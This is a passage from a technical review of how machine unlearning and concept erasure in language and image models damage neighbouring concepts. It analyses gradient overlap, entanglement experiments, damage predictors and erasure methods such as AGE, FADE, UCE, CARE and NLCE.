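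For a deep network, the relevant overlap is between gradients. The gradient for an input records how much a small change in each weight would change the model's output for it. Two inputs overlap strongly if their outputs depend on the same weights in the same way. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* restates a formula that Ren and Sutherland published in 2024 for the effect of one training step on input *x* on the model's answer to another input, *x′*:

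$$\Delta \log \pi(y \mid x') \;\approx\; -\eta \; \mathcal{A}(x') \; \mathcal{K}(x', x) \; \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

The left side is the change in the log probability of answer *y*. On the right, 𝒢 is the error signal from the training example, which *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes as supplying the "energy and direction" of the change. 𝒦 is the overlap between the gradients, and 𝒜 depends on how the model currently divides its probability among the possible answers to *x′*.

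*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) found that the similarity between two facts' gradients reliably indicated how editing one would affect the other. Even a fact and its negation had very similar gradients, which helps explain why models handle negated questions badly after an edit. In another case, the edit's new answer, "Syria", had a much higher gradient similarity than "Arabic", the correct answer to a related question. This can lead an edited model to repeat the new answer where it doesn't belong.

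Wording probably contributes as well. *What Should LLMs Forget* gives the example "Stephen King's first published novel is *Carrie*". Only the last word carries the fact, but most unlearning methods train against the entire sentence, including words that could appear in an answer about any novelist. This may be one reason why answers to questions with a similar structure get worse, although the paper found that unlearning changed the model's predictions mostly at the words that carried the fact.

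### Why damage can be lopsided

Overlap alone cannot explain the asymmetric damage in NetFive, because 𝒦, like cosine similarity, is the same in both directions. *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning* (2024) notes that in networks that behave almost linearly as their weights change, training on either of two examples affects the model's behaviour on the other by the same amount. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) proves a similar symmetry for a single training step.

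Erasure takes many steps and usually continues until the target is gone, so a concept that the model has learned thoroughly may need a larger total change than one it has barely learned. Erasing the well-learned concept would then shift its neighbour more, even if the overlap were the same. The size of the change can also depend on the replacement, which is what the edited model should draw instead of the target. If a springer is further than a setter from the replacement, erasing the springer requires a larger change.

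The same disturbance also does more damage to a neighbouring concept that the model handled poorly before the edit. Suppose that an edit lowers the raw score of the correct answer by one unit on two questions, each with two possible answers. If the model originally gave the correct answer a probability of 99%, that probability falls to 97%. If it originally gave it 60%, the probability falls to 36%, and the wrong answer becomes the more likely one.

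This would explain why images of oboes and bell cotes got worse whichever concept Bui and colleagues erased. Even a distant target overlaps slightly with these concepts, and a slight change may be enough to damage them. A small change could make a barely recognisable oboe unrecognisable, much as it could flip a close choice between two answers, although an image generator makes no such choice.

Together, these explanations imply that erasing a well-learned concept should harm a weakly learned neighbour more than the reverse. Researchers could test this with a grid like NetFive's if they recorded how strongly the model had learned each concept and how much each erasure changed the weights.

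### Couches that the model was supposed to keep

Dolgova and Stich tested their theory on image classifiers, which label pictures instead of generating them. When they removed the digit 9 from a classifier of handwritten digits, the digits whose representations were closest to 9 lost the most accuracy.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The classifier had to forget half of the training pictures of couches, so the closest neighbours of the deleted pictures were the remaining couch pictures. The table compares several methods with retraining from scratch. Influence unlearning estimates how the deleted pictures affected the weights and reverses that effect. Random labelling trains the model to give the deleted pictures arbitrary labels.

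| Method | Accuracy on all test pictures | Accuracy on new couches | Accuracy on couches to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 72.1% | 49.6% | 99.7% |
| Gradient ascent | 69.6% | 31.0% | 66.6% |
| Influence unlearning | 71.5% | 32.0% | 74.6% |
| Random labelling | 67.9% | 50.2% | 88.2% |
| Local teacher | 70.8% | 43.0% | 97.4% |

On the full test set, influence unlearning came within a point of retraining, but it was almost 18 points worse on new couches, so the damage again doesn't show in the overall figure.

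The results of random labelling fit the theory less well. It made the model worse at recognising the couches it was supposed to keep, but not new couches, where the theory also predicts damage. Incomplete forgetting may have masked the damage to new couches, since the model still recognised 73% of the deleted couches, compared with 47% after retraining.

That 47% also points to a cause of unnecessary damage. A model that has never seen the deleted couches still recognises about half of them, because it has learned from other couches. Training a model to give the deleted couches random labels therefore changes it more than forgetting requires, and the extra change affects similar pictures. Dolgova and Stich call this target mismatch, where the "target" is the answer the model is trained to give for a deleted picture.

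Their remedy, the local teacher, is a small network trained only on the kept pictures most similar to the deleted ones. Its guesses replace the random labels. When they trained the teacher on randomly chosen pictures instead, the edited model recognised only 20% of the deleted couches, far fewer than a retrained model would, and accuracy on new couches fell from 43.0% to 37.6%. This is good evidence that the damage depends on the imposed labels as well as on the overlap.

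The theory also implies that a method can look harmless on its own retain set while damaging similar concepts outside it. In a simplified model, training on all the retained data while randomly labelling the deleted data eventually restores the right answers on the retained examples, but not on new examples that partly overlap with the deleted ones. These proofs cover linear and logistic regression, so for large generators they indicate the likely pattern of damage but not its size.

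### Does separating the knowledge reduce the damage?

Overlap and damage could be correlated without one causing the other. To test for a causal link, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt changed the model but kept the data and unlearning methods the same (*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, 2026).

The experiment used six language models, each with 254 million parameters, trained on the same English Wikipedia text. Biology articles made up about 3.7% of the text. One model had ordinary training throughout. The other five were trained with selective gradient masking, a technique that directs knowledge of one subject into a reserved part of the network, for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps. This separated biology from other knowledge to different degrees.

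Three statistical measures confirmed that the representations of biology articles moved away from those of other articles as the share of masked training rose. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the models effectively formed two groups, three with more entanglement and three with less.

The researchers then used three methods to make every model unlearn biology. Weighted gradient ascent makes the model worse at predicting biology text, especially the words it predicts confidently, while continuing to train it on other text. Weight divergence regularisation trains the model on the other text while pushing its weights as far as possible from their original values. RMU scrambles the model's representations of biology text.

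Wybitul and colleagues compared the models at the same amount of forgetting, when the loss on biology text, a measure of how badly the model predicts it, had risen by 0.4. With weighted gradient ascent and RMU, the most separated models had about a quarter as much damage to other knowledge as the ordinary model. With weight divergence regularisation, the damage was lower by a factor of about 1.3, and the differences between models were within the margin of error.

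Medicine, chemistry and earth science were the closest neighbours, and none of the methods used articles about them during unlearning. Weighted gradient ascent again damaged these subjects about four times as much in the ordinary model as in the separated models. With weight divergence regularisation, the models ranked in the expected order, but their margins of error overlapped. RMU showed no clear order, perhaps because it did too little damage to these subjects for the experiment to detect one.

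This is the strongest evidence so far that entanglement helps to cause collateral damage, but Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the training technique may have changed other properties of the models too. Most obviously, it concentrates biology in a small set of weights, which may itself make that knowledge easier to remove. The models are also tiny by current standards, and the results are measured in loss, so they do not show how many medical questions a separated model would still answer correctly.

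The result seems to conflict with RippleBench, where ELM's damage curve hardly varied between four language models, but those models may have been about equally entangled. All four learned from large collections of general text, apparently without any attempt to keep biology separate, and Zephyr is a further-trained version of Mistral. If so, comparing them cannot show whether entanglement affects the damage.

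The choice of method made a large difference in both studies. In the six small models, RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to other knowledge as weight divergence regularisation. A developer working with an ordinary finished model will therefore probably gain more from changing the method than from changing the model, while someone training a new model can influence both. Rinberg and colleagues propose looking for a shared internal structure behind their matching curves. Measuring the entanglement of their four models would be a simple start.

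### Predicting the damage before unlearning

If overlap causes the damage, a developer should be able to estimate it in advance. Su and colleagues tried this in *PreUnlearn*, their study of unlearned Wikipedia passages.

The researchers sorted the passages into ten subjects and drew ten sets of 50 passages from each, giving 100 sets to unlearn. They removed each set separately from two language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using three methods: gradient ascent, NPO (which treats the unwanted text as a bad answer) and UNDIAL (which trains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions). They measured the effect by perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. With gradient ascent on Llama, perplexity rose on average to 5.2 times its original level on the removed passages, 3.8 times on passages from the same subject and 2.4 times on passages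 from other subjects.

The quantity to predict was a ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\log(\text{perplexity after} / \text{before}), \text{ passages to keep}}{\log(\text{perplexity after} / \text{before}), \text{ removed passages}}$$

A ratio of 0 means no collateral damage, and a ratio of 1 means the kept passages were affected as much as the removed ones. Llama's averages give a ratio of about 0.81 for the same subject and 0.54 for other subjects. Dividing by the effect on the removed passages prevents weak unlearning from looking precise.

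The predictor receives 80 measurements that can be calculated without unlearning anything. Some describe a single set of passages, such as how long the passages are, how varied their words are and how similar they are to one another. Others compare the removed set with the kept set. A sentence encoder turns each passage into a vector, and the predictor uses the distance and the cosine similarity between the two sets' average vectors. The distance was the most informative measurement. Removing sets of long passages, or of passages very similar to one another, also tended to do more damage.

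Su and colleagues tested the predictions on subjects missing from the predictor's training data. They left out each of nine subjects in turn, then tested a tenth that they had set aside from the start. The table shows the best *R*² among three types of predictor. An *R*² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

| Model and unlearning method | Nine subjects, each left out in turn | Tenth subject |
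|---|---|---|
| Llama, gradient ascent | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Llama, NPO | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Llama, UNDIAL | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Qwen, gradient ascent | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Qwen, NPO | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Qwen, UNDIAL | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Damage from UNDIAL was the easiest to predict and damage from NPO the hardest. The table somewhat overstates how well the method would work in practice, because a developer would have to choose a predictor without knowing which would do best. For gradient ascent on Qwen, one predictor scored 0.87 on the nine subjects but only 0.26 on the tenth, where a simpler one scored 0.75.

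Su and colleagues recommend using the predictions to rank risks, not to forecast exact damage, but their evidence on ranking is inconsistent. When they left out each subject in turn, they report rank correlations of up to 0.93 for gradient ascent and 0.86 to 0.90 for UNDIAL. A separate comparison on Llama, apparently with the same procedure, gives only 0.54 and 0.59. There, a predictor that used only the average vectors did as well as the full one for UNDIAL but clearly worse for the other two methods.

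Training the predictor also requires completed unlearning runs, and this study used 90 for each combination of model and method. That makes sense for a company that expects many removal requests, but not for one that wants to remove a single subject. The study did not cover methods such as RMU that act on internal representations, and a developer who changed a method's settings might have to retrain the predictor.

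The entanglement experiment reveals another weakness in PreUnlearn. Its measurements come from the texts and a separate sentence encoder, so they would be identical for all six small Wikipedia models. A predictor trained on the most entangled model could not predict that the same removal did only a quarter as much damage in another.

### What a symmetric distance leaves out

A measure that is the same in both directions can at best predict the average of the damage in the two directions. Suppose erasing springers damages setters by 40 percentage points and erasing setters damages springers by 10. The best single prediction for the pair is 25, which is wrong by 15 points each time. A developer erasing springers can still use such a measure to see that setters need checking and garbage trucks probably do not.

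Predicting the direction of damage requires information about each concept separately, such as how well the model already knows it. PreUnlearn includes some such measurements, and its maps of damage between subjects show that removing some subjects causes unusually broad harm, while others are unusually vulnerable. These measurements may partly explain why the full predictor does better than average vectors, but it also adds many other measurements.

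Dolgova and Stich use a more direct check. They copy the model, take one step of gradient ascent on the examples to forget, and measure how much accuracy falls on retained examples at different levels of similarity. They use the result to decide how many neighbours their local teacher should learn from, but the same check could also warn of damage with little compute. Unlike a distance, the result depends on how secure each neighbour is in that particular model, and a developer can repeat the check with the forgotten and retained concepts swapped. However, a single step cannot show how damage will build up over a full run or how a different method would behave.

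### Shared features or mixed neurons?

Two concepts could overlap because they have something in common, as two breeds of spaniel do, or because the network happens to use the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Interpretability researchers, who study what the parts of a network do, long suspected that the second kind of overlap was common. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network with fewer neurons than concepts has to represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons. A well-known neuron in an older image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. If most neurons were like that, erasing the concept of cats could easily damage the concept of cars, and a network that used separate neurons for unrelated concepts might avoid much of the harm.

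Cammarata disputes this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs, leaving 2% to 4% unexplained. Much of the apparent mixing comes from neurons whose job has expanded to include something related. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

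Other work supports parts of this account. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described about as sparsely with neurons as with the artificial features that researchers train to replace them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also describes neurons as sparse and predictable.

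*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. An edit may therefore have more places to disturb a neighbour in a large model, even if each neuron has a clear function.

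On balance, the neuron studies suggest that the overlap comes from features the concepts really share, which fits the concentration of damage near the target. But these studies do not measure collateral damage, and most image edits change cross-attention matrices, not the neurons studied. A shared feature can also be superficial. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Weakening this neuron to remove knowledge of password cracking could also make the model worse at naming the Gospel's author.

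## Which methods protect the neighbours in image models?

Editing a target concept rarely leaves its neighbours untouched, because they share features with it, but developers can limit the harm. Some methods replace the target with a concept close to it, and others train the model to keep named neighbours. A third group avoids changing directions that the concepts to be kept rely on, and a fourth applies the edit only where or when the target appears.

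### Choosing a closer replacement

Changing the target into its replacement also partly changes the neighbours, so a replacement closer to the target than the usual empty prompt should do less harm. Bui and colleagues tested this by erasing one concept from each of NetFive's five groups and repeating each erasure with seven different replacements.

Replacing the target with a synonym did the least harm to neighbours but removed the target least effectively. Two unrelated concepts did no better as replacements than the empty prompt. A broader category, such as "dog" for the springer, still harmed other members of the group and sometimes removed the target less completely. In all five groups, neighbours survived best when the replacement was a close relative, such as a Clumber spaniel for the springer or a moving van for the garbage truck. No replacement protected the oboe or the bell cote.

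Choosing a relative by hand is impractical for a long list of targets, so Bui and colleagues developed Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), which searches for one during training. For a single target, it solves

$$\min_{\theta'} \max_{c_r} \; \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_r) \rVert^2 \; + \; \lambda \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_r) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c_r) \rVert^2$$

The symbols are the same as in the basic erasure objective, and λ sets the weight of the second term. Training alternates between changing the replacement *c<sub>r</sub>* to increase the sum and changing the model weights θ′ to decrease it.

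The first term is large when the replacement differs from what the edited model currently draws for the target, which discourages synonyms. The second is large for concepts that the edit has disturbed, which tend to be close to the target because damage is mostly local. The search therefore looks for a concept that the edit is harming, and the next weight update repairs it.

On its own, the first term would favour a replacement as unlike the target as possible. AGE considers only the 100 concepts whose text vectors are closest to the target's, which saves computation and keeps the search close to the target. The replacement can be a mixture of several concepts, although Bui and colleagues found that some mixtures do not blend smoothly.

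In their main test on Stable Diffusion 1.4, they erased five Imagenette classes together and checked the other five, using four different splits. The table shows the averages. A class counts as recognised if it was among the classifier's top five labels. Adversarial Preservation is an earlier method from the same group.

| Method | Erased classes no longer recognised | Kept classes recognised |
|---|---|---|
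| Original model | 2.4% | 97.6% |
| ESD | 88.9% | 56.1% |
| UCE | 100% | 49.5% |
| Concept Ablation | 96.8% | 66.5% |
| MACE | 97.6% | 72.8% |
| Adversarial Preservation | 96.1% | 79.9% |
| AGE | 95.7% | 95.6% |

AGE preserved the kept classes almost completely, but Imagenette's classes have little in common, so this result doesn't show whether AGE protects close neighbours. AGE's advantage over ESD was also smaller on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where AGE scored 83.4% on the kept classes and ESD 75.5%, compared with 98.2% for the original model.

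The nudity test is more relevant to neighbours. The replacements that AGE found during editing included "model", "drawing" and "toy", which Bui and colleagues found to be more closely related to feet than to breasts or genitals. The edited model drew fewer exposed breasts and genitals than the models edited with ESD or UCE, but more feet. A developer would want this selectivity, and the choice of replacements plausibly explains it.

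Using a close relative as the replacement does not guarantee that neighbours are protected. When Thakral and colleagues used Concept Ablation to erase the Welsh springer spaniel, changing the replacement from "dog" to "English springer" lowered neighbour accuracy from 66.7% to 61.4%. The score combining removal and neighbour accuracy rose from 64.8 to 69.4, which implies that removal improved from 63% to about 80%. More thorough removal usually does more damage, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the replacement.

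Closely related concepts are also unsuitable as substitutes for some targets. If a developer erased a politician from a model by substituting the most similar politician, the model would produce fake pictures of the second politician instead.

*Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* steers the text encoder's output towards a broader concept, such as "painting" for Van Gogh, or towards a random direction, as RMU does in language models. For nudity, it is unclear which broader concept to use, so the method constructs a replacement vector instead. It takes the vector for a nudity prompt and subtracts the difference between the vectors for prompts such as "naked woman in the apartment" and "woman in the apartment".

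The layer at which a method imposes the replacement also matters. In the paper's preliminary experiment, steering the output of the text encoder's first layer towards random vectors reduced the share of nude images on risky prompts from 24.8% to 0.75%, but it also reduced the CLIP score on everyday captions from 0.310 to 0.187, a severe loss. Early layers hold partial features that many concepts share. The final method therefore changes only the first layer's weights but evaluates the result at the last layer, which represents the meaning of the whole prompt.

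### Naming neighbours in the training loss

FADE, an erasure method by Thakral and colleagues, explicitly specifies which neighbours the model should keep. It finds the five concepts whose pictures most resemble the target's, then trains a small set of added weights with three losses. Below, *N* is the set of neighbours and *T* is a set of pictures of the target.

The erasing loss is

$$\max\!\Big(0,\; \underset{c \in N}{\text{mean}}\, \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta}(c) \rVert^2 - \underset{x \in T}{\text{mean}}\, \lVert \epsilon_{\theta'}(c_e) - \epsilon_{\theta}(x) \rVert^2 + \delta \Big)$$

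It reaches zero once the edited model's response to the target is closer to the original responses to the neighbours than to the original response to the target, by a margin of δ. In effect, this makes the neighbours a collective replacement. The other two losses are simpler:

- The guidance loss, ‖ε<sub>θ′</sub>(*c<sub>e</sub>*) − ε<sub>θ</sub>(*c<sub>r</sub>*)‖², pulls the response to the target towards that of a neutral concept.
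- The adjacency loss, the mean of ‖ε<sub>θ′</sub>(*c*) − ε<sub>θ</sub>(*c*)‖² over the neighbours, penalises any change in the model's response to them.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the erasing loss (standard weight 3), the guidance loss (50) and the adjacency loss (1,000).

For the nine breeds, flowers and birds that Thakral and colleagues erased, FADE removed the target from at least 99.6% of pictures and kept average neighbour accuracy between 90% and 97%. No earlier method in their comparison came close to doing both. Accuracy still fell for some individual neighbours. Erasing the Welsh springer lowered it from 95% to 82% for the Brittany spaniel, and erasing the Barberton daisy lowered it from 94% to 77% for the gazania, a daisy-like flower.

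A test on 95 others showed that the protection extends beyond the five neighbours used in training. Among the ten closest neighbours, accuracy was higher for those less similar to the target.

Like SPM, FADE also avoided an error that Thakral and colleagues saw with ESD and Receler. After these two methods erased the blanket flower, a request for a black-eyed Susan, another flower, could produce a girl with a black eye, and "Sweet William flower" could produce a man. The edited models had lost the requested flowers but still responded to the ordinary words in their names.

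The 40 human judges also rated FADE above ESD and SPM, with combined scores for removal and preservation of 59.5, 49.4 and 49.1 respectively. For preservation of the neighbours alone, they scored SPM only eight points below FADE, a much smaller gap than the classifiers showed for several of the targets.

Thakral and colleagues also trained FADE without some of its losses, using the Welsh springer spaniel as the target.

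| Losses used | Target removed | Neighbours recognised |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 99.6% | 92.6% |
| Erasing and guidance | 25.4% | 80.2% |
| Guidance and adjacency | 28.0% | 95.1% |
| Erasing and adjacency | 100% | 76.1% |
| Erasing only | 43.6% | 90.4% |
| Guidance only | 31.8% | 78.2% |

The paper concludes that the adjacency loss preserves the neighbours, but the table does not clearly support this. Without that loss, neighbour accuracy falls by 12 points, while removal falls much further, from 99.6% to 25.4%. With the erasing loss alone, removal is 43.6% and neighbour accuracy is 90.4%. Adding the adjacency loss raises removal to 100% but lowers neighbour accuracy to 76.1%, the opposite of its intended effect on neighbours.

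Most rows cannot show how well a loss protects neighbours, because those versions left the target largely intact. Only two versions removed it almost completely, and they differ in the guidance loss, which raised neighbour accuracy from 76.1% to 92.6%. The losses evidently depend on one another in ways their names do not suggest. It is therefore not safe to assume that adding an adjacency loss to another method would be enough, especially as this experiment covered only one breed.

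### Removing only what kept concepts do not share

UCE achieves a similar aim without training. As Bui and colleagues explain, it extends an earlier editing method, TIME, with a term that preserves chosen concepts. Let *W* be one of the original cross-attention matrices and *W′* its edited version, and let *c<sub>k</sub>* run over the concepts to keep. With a term that discourages unnecessary change, the problem is

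$$\min_{W'} \; \sum_{e} \lVert W'c_e - W c_r \rVert^2 + \sum_{k} \lVert W'c_k - W c_k \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W' - W \rVert^2$$

The first sum makes each target act like its replacement, and the second holds the kept concepts in place. Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in one step:

$$W' = \Big( \sum_e W c_r c_e^\top + \sum_k W c_k c_k^\top + \lambda W \Big) \Big( \sum_e c_e c_e^\top + \sum_k c_k c_k^\top + \lambda I \Big)^{-1}$$

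The list of kept concepts also partly protects some concepts that are not on it. In the earlier example, the springer is (0.8, 0.6, 0) and the Clumber is (0.8, 0, 0.6). A cocker spaniel can be added with the same shared feature and a fourth axis of its own. If the list is empty and λ is very small, the Clumber and the cocker each receive 64% of the change intended for the springer. If the list contains the Clumber, the Clumber's share falls to zero. The cocker's share falls to 39% because it resembles the Clumber, but it is still poorly protected.

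UCE's results therefore depend on its list of concepts to preserve. In the comparison with FADE, Thakral and colleagues had UCE preserve only the general concept of a dog, a flower or a bird, whereas FADE trained on the five nearest neighbours. UCE's neighbour accuracy of 32% to 61% might have been higher with the same five on its list.

AdaVD leaves the weights alone and applies plain projection to the cross-attention values as the model runs. Upman and colleagues give the S-shaped gate that scales each removal as

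$$g(x) = \frac{s}{1 + e^{-p(x - \epsilon)}}$$

where *x* is the cosine similarity between *t*, the target's value vector, and *v*, the value vector for a word in the prompt. The constant *s* is the gate's maximum, and ε and *p* set where it opens and how sharply.

CARE, the method of Upman and colleagues, keeps this gate but changes the direction of removal. It first records the value vectors of a few concepts to keep, called anchors, as the rows of a matrix *B*. With *M* anchors, the new direction is

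$$d = \Big( \frac{1}{M} B^\top B + \gamma I \Big)^{-1} t$$

CARE then removes the part of *v* along *d* instead of along *t*. The matrix *B*<sup>⊤</sup>*B* is large in directions where the anchors have large components, so its inverse shrinks those parts of the target, leaving mostly what distinguishes the target from the anchors.

The shrinkage parameter γ controls how much the anchors affect *d*. When γ is very large, they have little effect and CARE behaves like AdaVD. As γ approaches zero, *d* becomes perpendicular to every anchor, and the edit leaves any combination of anchors unchanged.

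The spaniel example shows the drawback. The table gives the share of squared length that each breed's vector loses when the anchors are the Clumber and a general spaniel, (1, 0, 0), and the gate is fully open.

| Shrinkage parameter γ | Lost by the springer (target) | Lost by the Clumber |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 100% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 8% |
| Close to zero | 36% | 0% |

When γ is close to zero, the edit removes only the springer's axis, so the model may still draw some kind of spaniel. The middle setting is a much better compromise because it removes most of the springer and spares most of the Clumber.

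On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the setting γ had little effect up to 0.10 and a large effect by 0.20. When Upman and colleagues erased Bruce Lee, values of 0.05 and 0.10 left his CLIP score at about 30, close to the unedited model's 30.8, while 0.20 lowered it to 17.2. The score for Melania Trump also dropped sharply between 0.10 and 0.20. A developer who set γ slightly too low would therefore barely erase the target.

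The closest neighbours make poor anchors. In the Bruce Lee test, anchors related to the target raised his CLIP score from 17.2 to 22.9, so the edit removed less of him. They also worsened the FID for Tom Cruise, a kept celebrity, from 6.5 to 10.0. Anchors that resemble the target too closely protect the features that the edit needs to remove. The number of anchors mattered less than their type, and even two worked well.

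CARE generally changed pictures of kept concepts less than AdaVD did. When Bruce Lee was erased, the FID for Tom Cruise was 5.9 with CARE and 13.1 with AdaVD. When Van Gogh was erased, the FID for Caravaggio was 4.8 with CARE and 6.8 with AdaVD, although CARE did slightly worse than AdaVD on Andy Warhol. These gains are much smaller than AdaVD's lead over older methods, which had FIDs above 60 for Caravaggio in the same test.

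The Snoopy results are harder to interpret because two measures conflict. Mickey Mouse's FID was 4.4 with CARE and 5.7 with AdaVD, and SpongeBob's was 7.4 and 8.6, which suggests that CARE changed their pictures less. But an appendix shows that CARE reduced Mickey's CLIP score from 26.5 to 23.9 and SpongeBob's from 27.3 to 22.7, while AdaVD left both almost unchanged. Pictures that had barely changed should not become so much harder to recognise. One set of figures may contain an error, since SpongeBob's CLIP score was normal when CARE erased both Snoopy and Mickey. Until somebody repeats the test, these results are weak evidence that CARE protects cartoon characters better than AdaVD.

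Null-space methods apply the same idea to the weights. They allow only changes Δ*W* for which Δ*W c<sub>k</sub>* = 0 for every kept concept, so the model's response to those concepts is unchanged. SPEED is one such method, according to *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*. These methods have the same limitation as CARE with γ close to zero. The more directions the kept concepts occupy, the less of the target the edit can change, and if the target is a combination of kept concepts, the edit cannot change it at all.

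### Acting only where or when the target appears

Like AdaVD, SPM uses a gate to set how strongly it acts, but SPM's gate compares the whole prompt with the target, using both their words and their vectors.

A gate that turns on the edit when a prompt names the target cannot separate two subjects in one prompt. If somebody asks for a picture of Bill Clinton with another celebrity, Clinton's name activates the edit, which may then spoil both faces. GLoCE addresses this by restricting its edit to the part of the picture where the target appears.

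*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) found that limiting the location of the erasure did not fully protect neighbours, because GLoCE could still damage other breeds when it erased one. The paper's method, NLCE, uses three stages to combine control over location with explicit protection for neighbours.

NLCE begins by collecting neighbours from sources such as Wikipedia titles. It selects those with similar text vectors, discards abstract or obscure ones, and ranks the rest by visual similarity to the target. It then multiplies the key and value matrices by

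$$P = (I - \beta P_F) + \gamma P_N P_F$$

Here *P<sub>F</sub>* picks out the part of a vector that lies in the target's directions, and *P<sub>N</sub>* picks out the part that lies in the neighbours' directions. The bracket removes some of the target, and the last term puts back whatever the neighbours share with it. The numbers β and γ set the strength of each. (This γ is unrelated to CARE's.)

In the spaniel example, with both numbers set to 1 and the Clumber as the only neighbour, the Clumber's vector turns by 26 degrees, compared with 40 under plain projection. The springer's vector becomes a shorter copy of the Clumber's. This stage therefore also replaces the target with its neighbours, much as FADE's erasing loss does.

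At each denoising step, the second stage runs the U-Net once to find the parts of the picture that still respond to the target, then again with less attention to the target's words in those parts. The third stage sets the internal features to zero where the response is still strong.

Shi and colleagues erased two flowers and two dog breeds one at a time, then ten dog breeds together. The table shows the range across the four single erasures, then the results for the ten breeds.

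| Method | One erased: target still recognised | One erased: others recognised | Ten breeds erased: targets still recognised | Ten breeds erased: others recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | 0–4% | 43–59% | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| UCE | 0–32% | 49–62% | 3.6% | 10.2% |
| SPM | 4–28% | 60–69% | 43.2% | 58.1% |
| AdaVD | 0–60% | 61–71% | 34.4% | 60.0% |
| GLoCE | 28–92% | 74–79% | 78.0% | 78.3% |
| NLCE | 0–16% | 76–84% | 26.8% | 91.9% |

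NLCE had the best balance overall. Oddly, it preserved other breeds better after erasing ten breeds than after erasing one, probably because of another gate. When NLCE has several targets, it activates the edit for each one only if the prompt matches that target, so a request for a different breed may reach an almost unedited model. If so, the 91.9% mostly reflects how well the gate recognises prompts. It doesn't show that the projection itself can spare a hundred breeds while removing ten. The gate may also explain why more than a quarter of the pictures still showed the erased breeds.

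The scores may exaggerate the damage from all the methods, so the ranking is more reliable than the absolute figures. The original model scores exactly 100%, which suggests that Shi and colleagues either kept only pictures the classifier had recognised or scaled the results to make the original score 100%. If they kept only recognised pictures, any edit that altered the pictures would lower the score somewhat by chance, even if the model drew the breeds as well as before.

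Control over location helped most when two celebrities shared a prompt. NLCE and GLoCE removed the target almost completely and kept the other person recognisable in 93% to 97% of pictures, compared with 73% to 84% for AdaVD and 57% to 59% for UCE. The benefit does not extend to artists' styles, which cover the whole picture, so Shi and colleagues left styles out of their stage-by-stage tests. They also acknowledge that NLCE may not fully remove nudity in difficult cases unless the developer increases β and reduces γ, which somewhat lowers picture quality.

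### Selecting features, steps and tokens

Other methods locate the target concept inside the model. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* describes SAeUron, which uses a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to represent the image model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any one picture. SAeUron selects the features associated with the target.

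Suppressing those features would ideally leave alone any concept that does not use them, but this solves only part of the problem if neighbours are damaged mainly because they share real features with the target. Several spaniel breeds, for example, would still share a feature for long, wavy ears. A developer could leave that feature alone and suppress only those unique to the springer, but that leads to the same trade-off as in CARE.

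Some methods also limit an edit to certain denoising steps. The same paper describes SDErasure, which selects the steps that matter most to the target's appearance, and NeurErase, which switches off selected neurons during the early steps. Judging by MACE's results with celebrities, early intervention may damage the model's images of people with similar names.

ScaleErasure, from Wang and colleagues, chooses both when and where to edit in a next-scale autoregressive generator. It skips the two coarsest grids and also the finest ones, where only small details remain. In the grids between, it compares how strongly each token responds to the target and to unrelated concepts such as the sky or a beach, and edits only the tokens that respond mainly to the target.

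It also selects within each token. In Infinity, the model they used, a token consists of many separate yes-or-no choices, called bit channels. ScaleErasure runs the model with the user's prompt and again with the target alone, and edits only the channels where the two predictions are nearly the same. For those channels it replaces the prompt's prediction with

$$\ell_{\text{new}} = \ell_{\text{empty}} + \beta \, (\ell_{\text{safe}} - \ell_{\text{target}})$$

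where each ℓ is the model's raw score under an empty prompt, a safe concept or the target, and β sets the strength.

On prompts labelled sexual, ScaleErasure reduced the number of exposed body parts from 1,042 to 182, while ESD, the best of the adapted methods, left 296. ScaleErasure also had the best general picture quality. Selecting tokens was essential to that quality, but selecting bit channels made little difference, as FID worsened only from 2.91 to 3.08 without it.

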